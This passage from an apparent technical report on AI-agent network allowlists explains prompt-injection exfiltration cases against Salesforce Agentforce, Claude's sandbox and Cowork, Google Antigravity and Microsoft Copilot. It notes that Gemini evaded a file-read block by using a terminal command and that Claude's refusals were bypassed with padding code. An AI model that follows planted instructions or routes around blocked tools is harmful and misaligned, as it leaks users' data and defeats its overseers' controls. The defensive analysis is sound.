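The forumai runs also included a less obvious kind of leak. In 47 cases, the agent responded to a refused page by sending its full address to r.jina.ai, a public service that fetches pages for agents and returns their text. The service is legitimate, and using it is a sensible way around a refusal.

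But the address of a page can be private. It may name an internal project or a customer, or contain the code that opens a shared document to anyone with the link. These 47 requests revealed to an outside company exactly which page the agent was trying to read, while the 74 requests to Alibaba revealed only the machine's network address and the time.

A filter built around the Qwen scare would block the Alibaba host and allow the page-fetching service, which is the greater risk. A reputation score would probably also rank them the wrong way round. Parameter inspection might work, but only if the forwarded address contains something recognizable, such as an API key, and a code for opening a document may look like any other string. Default-deny blocks the service until someone adds it to the allowlist, which developers have good reason to do because it is useful. They could allow it only for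 agents that read public pages.

### When someone else takes the name

A made-up address becomes more dangerous when a stranger can claim it. One of the two Alibaba buckets, the file proxy, returned "AccessDenied" to the agent's requests, which suggests that it exists and has an owner. The other, the Beijing bucket, did not exist, and Le Recul warns that others could take the name. Cloud providers generally give a bucket name to the first customer who asks for it.

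Someone who claimed the `sanmaohe` bucket would probably not collect much data. The model rarely attempts the upload, it might invent a different bucket next time, and the one known payload was worthless. An attacker would probably gain more by feeding hostile content to agents. In the project with 11 made-up addresses, the agent passed Alibaba's error page back to the model, which read it "as frames of its own scene", according to the bug report that InsiderLLM quotes. A model that makes this mistake might well follow instructions planted in such a page.

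The invented names most useful to attackers are those that many copies of a model produce repeatedly. These include the GitHub owner names that Spira and colleagues studied, expired or never-registered domains in generated code, and the names of software packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that developers install by name from a public registry. InsiderLLM cites a study of 16 code models in which, on average, at least 5.2% of the package names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models did not exist. An attacker can upload malicious code under such a name and wait for an agent to install it.

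The control needed to stop this depends on where the attacker registers the name. If it is a new domain, a filter that blocks recently registered domains may catch it, and a default-deny policy will. If it is a GitHub account or a package, the host is one that most coding agents need, so their allowlists permit it. In that case the control has to check the owner or package name as well as the host, and accept only names that came from the user or the project's own files.

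## The expired Salesforce domain: judging a site by its age and reputation

An allowlist entry is only a domain name, and a domain can change owners. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found an expired domain on Salesforce's list of trusted sites and bought it for $5. They then tricked Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, into sending customer data to it. Noma called the attack ForcedLeak.

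### From a contact form to a $5 domain

Salesforce sells software for tracking customers. Its Web-to-Lead feature saves the text a visitor enters in a public form to a company's records as a "lead", meaning a possible customer. Anyone can therefore put text where an Agentforce agent will later read it. According to Nytro's *ForcedLeak* (2025), a repost of Noma's full report, the name, company and email fields hold 40 or 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000, so Noma wrote its instructions there.

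The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the agent to check the new lead and answer its questions. The agent then followed the description as if it were part of the request. It looked up the leads' email addresses and ended its reply with a small image from `cdn.my-salesforce-cms.com` whose URL parameters contained those addresses. The employee's browser requested the image to display the reply, and Noma's server logged the request.

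Salesforce had an egress control against this kind of leak. Its pages came with a Content Security Policy, a list of sites the browser may load images from. One of the list's 22 entries for other hosts was `*.my-salesforce-cms.com`. The policy compared names correctly, unlike the faulty rules in Claude Code and Browser Use, but nobody had removed the entry when the domain expired.

The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard scale. The expired domain was probably less important than Noma's report suggests. The report treats it as indispensable because no data could have left without a way past the list. But the list also contained `*.amazonaws.com`, and any Amazon cloud customer can get an address there, as the security company PromptArmor warns in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026). A real attacker might therefore not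 have needed to buy the expired domain, which cost $5.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025 and published it on September 25. Between those dates, Salesforce took back the domain and, from September 8, enforced a stricter list called Trusted URLs. Administrators at each customer company must now approve an outside domain before an agent can link to it, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, the web app replaces links to unapproved domains with the text `[URL_REDACTED]`, so the browser has no image to request. The filter has also removed legitimate links. One administrator complained of losing links to the company's own help articles even after listing the domains.

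Trusted URLs checks links in replies, so data can still leave by other routes. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) records that Capsule Security again found a way to get data out of Agentforce through a public form. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* reports that the data left by email, which bypassed Trusted URLs. The original weakness also remains in the allowlists that customers now keep for themselves, since any domain on them can expire.

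### What goes into a score

A reputation filter checks a domain's record at the time of the request, so it doesn't depend on an old decision to trust the domain. The simplest kind checks only age and blocks every domain registered in, say, the past 30 days. More detailed scores also use other evidence, and the filter's operator sets a threshold for warning or blocking.

Even a domain's age can be hard to find. The usual sources are WHOIS and its successor RDAP, public services that return a domain's registration record, but European privacy law can keep the registration date hidden. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) got dates from these services for only 62% of 690,502 phishing domains. They reached 76% by adding archived lists of registered names, databases of past DNS lookups and the public logs of website certificates. These extra sources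 show when a domain first appeared, which is also useful because a domain may sit unused for months after someone buys it.

An expired domain can therefore have two ages. If the old registration lapses completely, the next buyer gets a new registration date, but the old DNS lookups remain in the databases. Registrars auction some expired names before deleting them, and those keep their original registration date. The $5 price suggests that Noma made an ordinary new registration, in which case a filter based on registration date would have treated `my-salesforce-cms.com` as new, while one based on the first DNS sighting would have treated it as an established Salesforce domain.

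A domain's hosting is weak evidence of whether it is malicious. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, found 43% of attackers' domains on the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors. A huge number of honest sites also use Cloudflare, so a filter can't count its use as evidence against a domain. A valid certificate is also weak evidence that a site is honest, because anyone can get one for free.

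The registrar, the company that sold the domain, can be more informative. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) estimated that at one registrar, 6,921 of every 10,000 registrations were malicious. Few registrars have a rate that high, and the big ones that sell the most domains to attackers also have many honest customers.

Attackers also tend to buy domains in batches, so a filter can give a lower reputation score to domains registered in the same batch as a known malicious one. *INFERMAL* (2025) cites a study that used a few malicious domains to find others registered in the same clusters. Of the domains found this way, 73% later appeared on block lists, which are shared lists of known malicious sites.

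### Most new sites are harmless

New domains are almost certainly more likely to be malicious than old ones, as an age rule assumes, but most are still harmless. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) followed the public stream of new website certificates for 28 days in October 2026. Of the 21.7 million domains in the stream, 552,809 had a working website. The team's detector, a pair of small AI models that browse a site and check its claims, investigated all of these and flagged 4,054. People then confirmed 4,042 as scams, or 0.7% of the working sites.

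The team checked 2,000 of the sites the detector had passed and found one scam. At that rate, the detector would have missed about 270 across the whole stream, though one case is too little to support a firm estimate. The count also leaves out malicious sites that aren't scams, such as servers that only collect stolen data, and certificate logs include renewals by older sites. Still, by this count, blocking every working site in the stream because its certificate was new would have been wrong about 99 times in 100.

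### Attackers with old domains

Mashood and Nabeel measured how old malicious domains are when scanners first detect them. They used VirusTotal, a service that checks sites with many security companies' scanners, and collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared there between January and May 2026 and that at least five scanners had flagged. They classed 89% as registered by attackers. Of the attacker-registered domains whose age they could calculate, 7.4% were detected within a day of registration and 29.9% within a week. The median age at detection was 60 days, and a tenth were older than 403 days.

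A 30-day rule would thus have covered between 30% and 50% of these domains when they were detected. The true coverage could be higher, because some domains were surely in use before any scanner noticed them and so were younger when they did their harm. It could also be lower, because Mashood and Nabeel counted nearly every domain over three years old as a hacked legitimate site, which excludes attackers who bought an old domain. The figures also don't distinguish attackers who waited on purpose from those the scanners were slow to find.

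Phishing domains are generally caught younger. In Lim and colleagues' data from July 2021 to October 2024, the median time from registration to detection was 16 days for domains that attackers registered themselves. The median varied widely by imitated brand, from 1.4 days for the US Postal Service to 440 days for Microsoft. An office agent is more likely to come across a fake Microsoft login page than a fake parcel notice, and a 30-day rule would miss most of the Microsoft fakes.

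An age rule misses almost all hacked sites, and nobody knows exactly how common they are. Mashood and Nabeel put them at 10.7% of malicious domains. Lim and colleagues put them at about a third of phishing domains, but their "compromised" group is whatever remained after they set aside domains with brand names, misspellings or random-looking names, and domains bought in bulk. Half of that group was caught within 86 days of registration. Few honest businesses would build a site and have it hacked that quickly, so the group probably includes many domains that attackers registered under ordinary names. Lim and colleagues also excluded shared services such as `blogspot.com`.

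Long before AI agents existed, attackers could re-register an expired domain and reach the people and systems still using it. *The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (2014) found 214 expired domains in Europe's registry of network addresses that would have let a buyer take over 773 blocks of addresses, most of them still in use. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes an analytics service that closed in 2014. Years later, someone re-registered its domain and used it to serve code that steals card numbers. More than 40 online shops were still loading scripts from it.

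### How late block lists are

Block lists don't depend on a domain's age, so in principle they can catch an old domain as easily as a new one, but only after someone has found the site. Kaur and colleagues checked each of their 4,042 scam sites against four widely used protections as soon as their detector flagged it, and kept checking for a week.

| Protection | Blocked when the detector found the site | Blocked within seven days |
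|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% |

All four together blocked only 27.5% of the sites at the start. The seven-day figures may overstate how many sites would normally be blocked, because the researchers had reported every site to all four companies.

The lists also differ in how soon they add a domain. Lim and colleagues compared other lists with that of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. The same domains reached four other lists a median of two to four days later, and one list took 64 days. Some sites may never be listed. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that found 77,391 new addresses belonging to known phishing campaigns, nearly 20% of which were not flagged by any of VirusTotal's 90 scanners. The paper treats this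 as evidence that the sites hide well, but some of them may have been harmless.

Together, the four protections in the scam study blocked 61% of the password-stealing sites, but only 17% of the other scams. Security companies have spent years looking for fake login pages, but a server that collects data from misled agents doesn't need a web page at all. Noma's server only had to log requests for an image. A scanner that visited such a server would find nothing suspicious, and no human victim would see it and report it. Block lists are therefore likely to do worse against exfiltration than any of these figures suggest.

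### Six true alarms and 200 false ones

Reputation filters have the same problem as URLGuard. Malicious sites are so rare that false alarms can outnumber correct ones. In a hypothetical case, an agent visits 10,000 destinations, of which 10 are malicious. A reputation rule that catches 60% of the malicious sites and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones would raise 6 correct alarms and about 200 false ones.

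| | Malicious (10) | Legitimate (9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | about 200 |
| Let through | 4 | about 9,790 |

Only 6 of the 206 alarms, about 3%, are real. Even if the rule caught all 10 malicious sites, 95% of its alarms would still be false. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.1% would help far more, leaving about 10 false alarms beside the 6 real ones.

Real detectors can wrongly flag far more than 2% of legitimate sites. Kaur and colleagues also tested BeyondPhish, which judges a site on fixed features of its pages, address, domain and social media accounts. It caught 70% of the scams, and 87% of the sites it flagged were scams. Because half the sites in that test were scams, these figures imply that it flagged about 11% of the legitimate ones. Its reported accuracy implies an even higher share. Among the 10,000 invented destinations, it would raise about 1,080 false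 alarms and catch 7 malicious sites.

Low false-alarm rates are possible, since the team's own detector wrongly flagged only 12 of more than half a million live sites. It treats a recent registration as one clue and looks for others. On a page offering a free backpack, for instance, it let the countdown run out and detected that it restarted, then filled in the survey with made-up details until the page asked for a credit card. This process takes a median of 44 seconds per site, while looking up the registration date takes a fraction of a second.

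### When the visitor is an agent

Companies already apply such filters to agents. Microsoft lets customers route traffic from agents built in Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, through the same proxy that filters employees' browsing, with the same block lists and categories. But the filter's errors have different consequences for agents than for employees.

Most people spend the working day on a few familiar sites, which rarely set off a reputation filter. An agent asked to compare suppliers may open the sites of several hundred small firms within an hour, many obscure and some new. At a hypothetical false-positive rate of 2%, 500 such sites would produce 10 false alarms in a single task.

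A person who gets a warning may also know something the filter's maker doesn't, such as that a friend's bakery opened last week. An agent seldom has such knowledge. If the software lets the model decide whether to heed the warning, an attacker can influence that decision, for example by writing on the page that supplied the link that security tools sometimes flag the site by mistake. Passing the warning to the user brings back the problem of people clicking through warnings.

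For most agents, it is probably better to block a flagged site outright and tell the model that the site is unavailable. An agent doing research can usually find the same facts elsewhere, so a false positive does little harm. But an agent that has to register someone for a conference can't use a different site, and conference sites are often new. Someone has to be able to make exceptions for such cases, which brings back a little of the work of maintaining an allowlist.

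Block lists can also be too slow. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which 75% of phishing victims may have reached the site before block lists included it. Exfiltration can be even quicker, since it may take only one request. Domains under endings such as `.top` cost as little as $1, so an attacker could use a new one for each victim and abandon it before anyone lists it. An age rule stops this unless the attacker bought the domains a few months ahead.

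### Where scoring earns its place

There is still a strong case for scoring where an allowlist isn't practical. It adds little work, because a filter can store each domain's result and reuse it on repeat visits. It also catches careless attackers, and there are many of them. The 29.9% of domains that scanners caught within a week of registration come to about 346,000 in five months, and a rule that blocked domains for their first week would have stopped all of them during that week.

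Scoring may work best on the allowlist itself. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* points out that website administrators have no standard way to notice that a domain they depend on has expired or is about to. But each night they can look up the registration date of every domain on their list and compare it with the date they added the entry. If the registration is newer, the domain has almost certainly lapsed and someone has registered it again. A list the length of Salesforce's needs about 20 lookups, and false alarms should be very rare, because a domain's registration date hardly ever changes while its owner keeps renewing it. If Salesforce had run this check, it would probably have found Noma's purchase by the next morning. An alert before each expiry date would have let it renew the domain and prevent the purchase.

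## Claude's code sandbox: leaks through services on the allowlist

Data can leak through an allowlisted domain even if its owner never changes. In October 2025 and January 2026, security researchers got Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to send private data to a stranger through `api.anthropic.com`. The domain was on the allowlist and Anthropic owned it throughout, but anyone can open an account there.

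### What the sandbox can reach

When someone asks Claude for a spreadsheet or a data analysis, Claude often writes a program to produce it. Anthropic runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment on its own servers that lasts for one session. Many programs need packages from the internet, so blocking all network access would limit what Claude can build.

Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, the help page for this feature, describes four network settings. An organization can turn network access off, permit package managers only, permit package managers plus domains it chooses, or permit everything except a legal blocklist. The package managers include npm, PyPI and GitHub. People on the Free, Pro and Max plans start with access to approved package sources, while Enterprise organizations start with no access. The page gives contradictory defaults for Team plans.

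The page warns that hidden instructions could make Claude leak data over the network, and recommends that users watch Claude and stop it if it does something unexpected. Turning off network access doesn't affect connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as a company's document store, so data can still leave through them.

### An upload to someone else's account

Security researcher Johann Rehberger looked up which domains "package managers only" permitted. The first entry was `api.anthropic.com`, the address that programs use to call Anthropic's services. One of those services, the Files API, stores each uploaded file in the account whose API key came with the request, regardless of who sent it.

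*Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the resulting attack. The user asks Claude to summarize a document that contains planted instructions. Claude follows them, retrieves the user's most recent conversation through its memory feature and saves it as a file in the sandbox. It then runs a few lines of code that use the attacker's API key to upload the file to the attacker's account, where the attacker can download it. One upload can hold 30 megabytes, and the attacker can request several in the instructions.

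The attack worked on the first try, but then Claude began to refuse, apparently because an API key in plain text looked suspicious. Disguising the key with simple encodings didn't reliably help. Rehberger got past the refusals by surrounding the harmful code with harmless lines, such as one that prints "Hello, world".

Rehberger reported the leak on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling the leak a model safety issue. On October 30 it reversed that decision, confirmed that such leaks count as security vulnerabilities, and blamed a mistake in its process. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

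### The same leak in Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, a version of Claude for office work on a person's own files. Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's real one. The virtual machine can open only the folders the user has chosen and connect only to network destinations on an allowlist.

Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Rehberger's method still worked. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of real estate documents and uploads a Word file found online. The file poses as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for Claude, and hides an injection in white, 1-point type with compressed line spacing. When the user asks for an analysis of the folder, Claude uploads the largest file, a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's account.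 Cowork never asks the user to approve anything.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. In a second test, with the text planted in a software integration guide, Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records, even though it resists injections better.

Anthropic had told Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions. Willison thought this was unfair to people who don't program. The attack supports his view, because the only visible sign of it was a `curl` command inside a collapsed box.

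### Anthropic's fix

TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported at the time that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a later 2026 engineering post, explains the change. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts all traffic to `api.anthropic.com`. It forwards only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

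The proxy has to be on the user's side because only the virtual machine can identify where a request came from. An upload from Cowork looks the same at Anthropic's servers as an upload from any other customer's program.

This is essentially what Rehberger had proposed, and it should stop both versions of the attack in Cowork. The post doesn't mention a similar change to the chat sandbox, where he first found the leak. The new proxy is also custom software, which Anthropic considers the weakest part of such systems because its own allowlist proxy failed while its standard isolation tools held up. The new proxy runs in the same virtual machine as Claude's code, so a program that gained full control of that machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

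### Where data goes and whose account receives it

The allowlist in Cowork compared addresses correctly. An ordinary upload and the attacker's upload differ only in a detail that it never checked.

| | Ordinary upload | Attacker's upload |
|---|---|---|
| Host | `api.anthropic.com` | `api.anthropic.com` |
| API key | The user's | The attacker's |
| Who can read the file | The user | The attacker |
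| Allowlist's decision | Permit | Permit |

An allowlist checks which domain data is sent to, but on a shared service the account determines who receives it. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that permitting a domain permits everything an agent can do there. Allowing `api.anthropic.com` so that Claude could work also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

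Such a leak is also hard to find afterwards, because the log shows a successful, authorized call to a trusted service.

The model may also fail to detect an attack. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so Claude had no foreign instruction to detect. A default-deny allowlist would have blocked that address, but not a service on the list where the attacker had an account.

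### A request logger on Google's default list

Google's coding agent, Antigravity, lets its Gemini model control a browser that has an allowlist. According to PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, the default list included `webhook.site`, which gives any visitor a personal URL and shows them every request sent to it. Developers use the site for testing, but an attacker can also use it to collect stolen data.

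In the demonstration, a user asks Gemini to follow an online guide to an Oracle product. The guide contains hidden instructions to gather code and passwords. Antigravity's settings blocked Gemini's file-reading tool from opening the file that held the passwords, so Gemini printed the file with a terminal command instead. It then put the contents into a `webhook.site` URL and had the browser open it. The attack works only if the browser feature is on, but PromptArmor found three other leaks that don't need it.

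Google already warned new users about the risk of data exfiltration, so PromptArmor published without reporting the flaw first. Removing `webhook.site` from the allowlist would fix this leak, and few agents need the site for their work. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) later described another leak, through images that Antigravity displays in its chat window.

### Microsoft addresses that passed requests on

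A permitted service that loads URLs on request can also leak data, even if the attacker has no account there. An agent can ask the service to load the attacker's URL with the private data included in that URL.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files. An email planted instructions that made Copilot put private data into the URL of an image. As in the Salesforce case, the page's Content Security Policy allowed images only from listed sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams address that fetches previews of other pages. Without the user clicking anything, the browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams fetched the attacker's URL.

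A year later, the same product had the same kind of vulnerability through a different allowed domain. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains how a link to Copilot's search page could carry instructions in its parameters. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot looked up an email and wrote its title, which sometimes contains a login code, into an image URL. A filter was supposed to turn images in Copilot's answers into plain text, but it ran only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image. The image URL pointed to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the allowlist as `*.bing.com`. Bing's image search fetches any image URL it receives, so it sent the attacker's server a request with the email title in the path.

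Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and rated it critical. Varonis advises companies to check their allowlists for any domain that fetches URLs supplied by users. These domains are hard to spot because the fetching may be a minor feature of a large site. Whoever listed `*.bing.com` was probably thinking of Bing's own images, and Microsoft missed the problem on its own domains.

### Domains that people commonly list

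Few administrators would knowingly allow a request logger, but the domains most useful to a coding agent have similar problems. PromptArmor's allowlist guide covers the common ones.

| Entry | Why people add it | How an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org`, `npmjs.com` | To install JavaScript packages | The agent publishes the data in a package that the attacker can open |
| `github.com`, `raw.githubusercontent.com` | To download code | The agent puts the data in a public repository or a gist, a shared snippet of text |
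| `google.com`, `docs.google.com` | To open company documents | The agent submits the data to the attacker's Google Form |
| `*.amazonaws.com` | To reach one storage bucket at Amazon | The attacker opens a bucket under the same domain |
| `*.blob.core.windows.net`, `*.cloudapp.azure.com` | To reach one storage container or server at Microsoft | The attacker rents one under the same domain |

The wildcards are the easiest to misuse because they allow requests to every customer's bucket or server, as `*.amazonaws.com` did on Salesforce's list. A bucket's owner can log the URLs that others request from it, including any data in them, so the attacker doesn't have to find an upload feature or supply a key.

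Hostile content can also enter the sandbox through these sites. An attacker can keep instructions on a page on GitHub and change them during an attack, so that the agent returns for new ones.

For each new domain, PromptArmor recommends asking who controls it, whether it gives customers their own addresses, and whether an agent could submit data there with someone else's key or to someone else's page. Most entries on Claude Code's own default list would fail this check or come close. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a new environment can reach the domains on this published list, which has more than 130 entries. They include `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com`, `gist.github.com` and Cloudflare's storage domain, as well as Datadog and Honeycomb, which collect logs from customers' programs. An attacker with an account at Datadog or Honeycomb could probably use an API key to receive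 data there, as Rehberger did at Anthropic.

A long default list still blocks any server an attacker sets up under their own domain, which is enough to stop careless attacks. But it provides little protection against someone who has read the list, which is public.

### Narrower entries

The simplest improvement is to replace `*.amazonaws.com` with the full hostname of the one bucket the agent needs. This removes every other customer's bucket from the allowlist and takes only the time to look up the name. The same change won't work for `api.anthropic.com` or `docs.google.com`, where all customers share one host.

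When customers share a host, a rule can also include the path. The firewall for GitHub's coding agent accepts entries such as `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/`, which permits that folder and everything below it but not `project-2`. On GitHub, such a rule can restrict an agent to one owner's projects. It can't restrict an agent to one account on the Files API, because every customer uploads to the same path and the account is identified by the API key.

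The control must also be able to read the URL path, which encryption usually hides. The sandbox in the local version of Claude Code checks only host names by default, according to Anthropic, so its domain rules can't distinguish one GitHub project from another.

### Read-only requests

Every web request has a method, which specifies the kind of action the sender wants. GET usually retrieves a page, while POST usually submits data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a setting that permits only GET and two similar methods, HEAD and OPTIONS.

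A read-only rule would have stopped the uploads to Anthropic's Files API, which use POST. It would also stop an agent from publishing an npm package or pushing code to GitHub. But it would have permitted the Antigravity, EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacks, which all used ordinary GET requests with the data in the URL.

Some services save data even when it arrives by GET. Willison (2026) describes a leak in Superhuman, an email app whose list of permitted sites included `docs.google.com`. Google Forms accepts a completed form as a single URL, so loading that URL stored the victim's data where the attacker could read it. The read-only setting is still worth using for an agent that only downloads packages, because it prevents large uploads and doesn't interfere with the agent's work. Each URL can carry only a small amount of data, but that is enough for a password.

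### Fixing the account at a proxy

Cowork's new proxy solves the account problem by rejecting every key except the session's own. Anthropic does something similar for GitHub when Claude Code runs in the cloud. All GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy, which Anthropic says answers API requests only for repositories the user attached to the session. Requests for other repositories get an error. Having `github.com` on the default list is therefore less dangerous there than it looks, but an agent could still leak a secret by committing it to an attached repository that is public.

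The GitHub proxy also holds the user's real credentials and adds them after a request has left the sandbox. Claude Code can do the same for other services through what Anthropic calls network secrets. Claude can then use a key without seeing it, so an injection can't make it reveal the key. Unlike Cowork's proxy, this protection doesn't by itself stop an agent from uploading the user's files with the attacker's key.

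Adding a network secret also lets the agent reach the host the secret belongs to, even when the allowlist would otherwise block that host, which an administrator might not expect.

The main drawback of this approach is that someone has to write a separate rule for each service, because services may identify the account by a key, a path or a field in the request body. A company can do this for the two or three services that hold its most sensitive data, but is unlikely to do it for 130 domains. Account rules also don't stop a service from passing a request on, as Bing did, so Anthropic had to block those headers separately.

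### Separate lists for separate tasks

Giving each task its own allowlist reduces the number of services an attacker can use in any one task. For example, an agent that updates Python packages doesn't need access to Amazon storage, and one that reads invoices doesn't need npm. GitHub's *Network Permissions* documentation describes how developers can build such lists for automated agent workflows from named groups, such as `python` for Python's package sites or `containers` for Docker Hub and its competitors. GitHub's own domains are always on the list, so every task can reach at least that one large service.

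Codex runs each task in two phases, according to OpenAI. A setup phase first installs the software the project needs, with network access and any secrets the user has provided. Codex then deletes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline. By the time the model reads an untrusted file, it has neither the secrets nor a way to send them. The remaining risk is that a malicious package could run during setup, with access to both the secrets and the network.

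Claude Code has the narrowest version, an allowlist for a single command. In auto mode, where a second model reviews Claude's actions in place of the user, Claude names the hosts a command needs, and the reviewer approves or rejects them along with the command. The approved hosts are reachable only while the command runs. This saves people from writing lists, but it means a model is again deciding which hosts to allow. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer let through about 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. An administrator can turn off these temporary lists by locking the allowlist.

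### Fewer prompts

Anthropic introduced the sandbox in Claude Code partly so that developers wouldn't have to approve every command. Claude Code originally asked before writing a file, running most commands or using the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, where people approve requests carelessly, which also worries NVIDIA's team. In Anthropic's usage data, people approved about 93% of the requests, but most of those were surely harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them.

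Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) proposed setting the limits beforehand instead. Inside the sandbox, Claude can change files in the project folder and run commands without asking, but can reach only approved domains. The file and network limits depend on each other. If the network were open, Claude could send out any file it could read, and if it could change any file, it could alter the sandbox's settings and open the network.

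The company said this reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the announcement, specifies that the figure came from internal use.

The 84% reduction is good evidence that a sandbox can be more convenient than constant approvals, but weaker evidence about allowlists in particular. The figure covers prompts of every kind, and many of the eliminated prompts probably concerned files or harmless commands that never used the network. Anthropic's engineers may also work with a more predictable set of domains than other developers do. The figure doesn't measure how often a command failed because the sandbox blocked something it needed.

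### Defaults in Codex, Claude Code and GitHub's agent

The three companies start from quite different settings.

| Agent | What it can reach at first | What happens when it needs another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, in the cloud | Nothing, once setup is over | The user turns on internet access and picks a list |
| Claude Code, on the user's computer | Anything its commands can reach, because the sandbox is off | With the sandbox on, the list starts empty and Claude Code normally asks about each new domain |
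| Claude Code, in the cloud | More than 130 common development domains | The user adds the domain to the environment |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | GitHub and a recommended list of package sites | The firewall blocks the request and reports it, and an administrator can add the domain |

Codex has the safest default, which is no internet access. When someone turns access on, OpenAI offers a ready-made list of about 70 domains, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. If those entries cover subdomains, as domain entries do in GitHub's firewall, they permit Google Forms and every customer's server at `cloudapp.azure.com`. For its own staff, OpenAI permits expected domains, blocks some others and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

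The local version of Claude Code has the strictest allowlist but the weakest default, because developers have to turn the sandbox on themselves. Anthropic explains that even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's page-loading tool follows separate rules, and connectors run outside the sandbox. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. If the sandbox can't start because software is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. Administrators can change these last two behaviors, and a company that relies on the sandbox for security should do so.

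GitHub's firewall has similar gaps. It covers programs that the agent starts from its shell, but not connectors or the setup steps that run beforehand. GitHub warns that the firewall isn't a complete security solution and that a sophisticated attack may get around it.

### What blocked domains break

Apparently none of these companies has published how often a blocked domain makes a build or task fail, but their documentation lists tools that stop working. In Claude Code's cloud version, the GitHub proxy rejects one of GitHub's two programming interfaces, so the standard `gh pr` and `gh issue` commands for pull requests and issues fail. Bun, a JavaScript tool, has trouble fetching packages through the security proxy. In the local sandbox, most database programs can't connect even to a permitted host, because they don't support proxies.

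Users report similar trouble with Codex. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer's tests couldn't reach the stock-trading service they were meant to check. Another user replied that the program had to be set to use Codex's proxy. A third had put a domain on the allowlist and still couldn't reach it. *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist* reports errors from every custom domain, even with unrestricted access selected.

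These are only a few complaints, and people whose builds work don't post about it. But the complaints suggest that the proxy, not the allowlist, causes some of the problems, and adding more domains won't fix those. A developer who sees only "network unreachable" can't easily tell which of the two caused the error, and may turn the whole control off.

GitHub's agent handles this better. When its firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request, the page where developers review the agent's changes. The warning shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. An administrator can then permit that one address. GitHub could use these warnings to count how many pull requests involve a blocked domain and how often an administrator later adds that domain to the allowlist.

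## AWS's domain filter for agents: what the network can and cannot read

Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's agent come with filters, but a company that runs its own agents on rented servers has to set one up itself. *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains how to do this for an agent's web browser. This filter can read the name of the site an agent contacts, but not the rest of the URL.

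### The route out

AgentCore, an AWS service, gives agents a browser, a place to run code and a server to run on. In the guide, the browser sits in a private subnet, a part of the network whose machines have no public internet address. The administrator routes all its outbound traffic through a gateway, which replaces the machine's private address with its own, and then through a firewall. The firewall reads the host name in each request and drops the request if the name is not on the allowlist.

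The sample allowlist has six entries: Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, AWS's documentation, two sites that supply Python packages, and `.amazonaws.com`. Each entry starts with a dot, so it also covers subdomains. AWS warns that `.amazonaws.com` is broad but recommends it for browsers that need AWS services. Salesforce's list had a similarly broad entry, `*.amazonaws.com`.

It also offers a better option, a private connection to the AWS service that doesn't cross the internet. *Prevent data exfiltration*, a broader AWS guide, includes a rule for such connections that blocks access to any storage bucket outside the company's own organization. With this rule in place and `.amazonaws.com` off the allowlist, an agent can still use the company's buckets but can't upload to anyone else's.

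The gateway replaces each machine's address before traffic reaches the firewall, so the firewall's log would show the gateway's address instead of the requesting agent's. The broader guide puts the firewall first, which makes a leak easier to trace.
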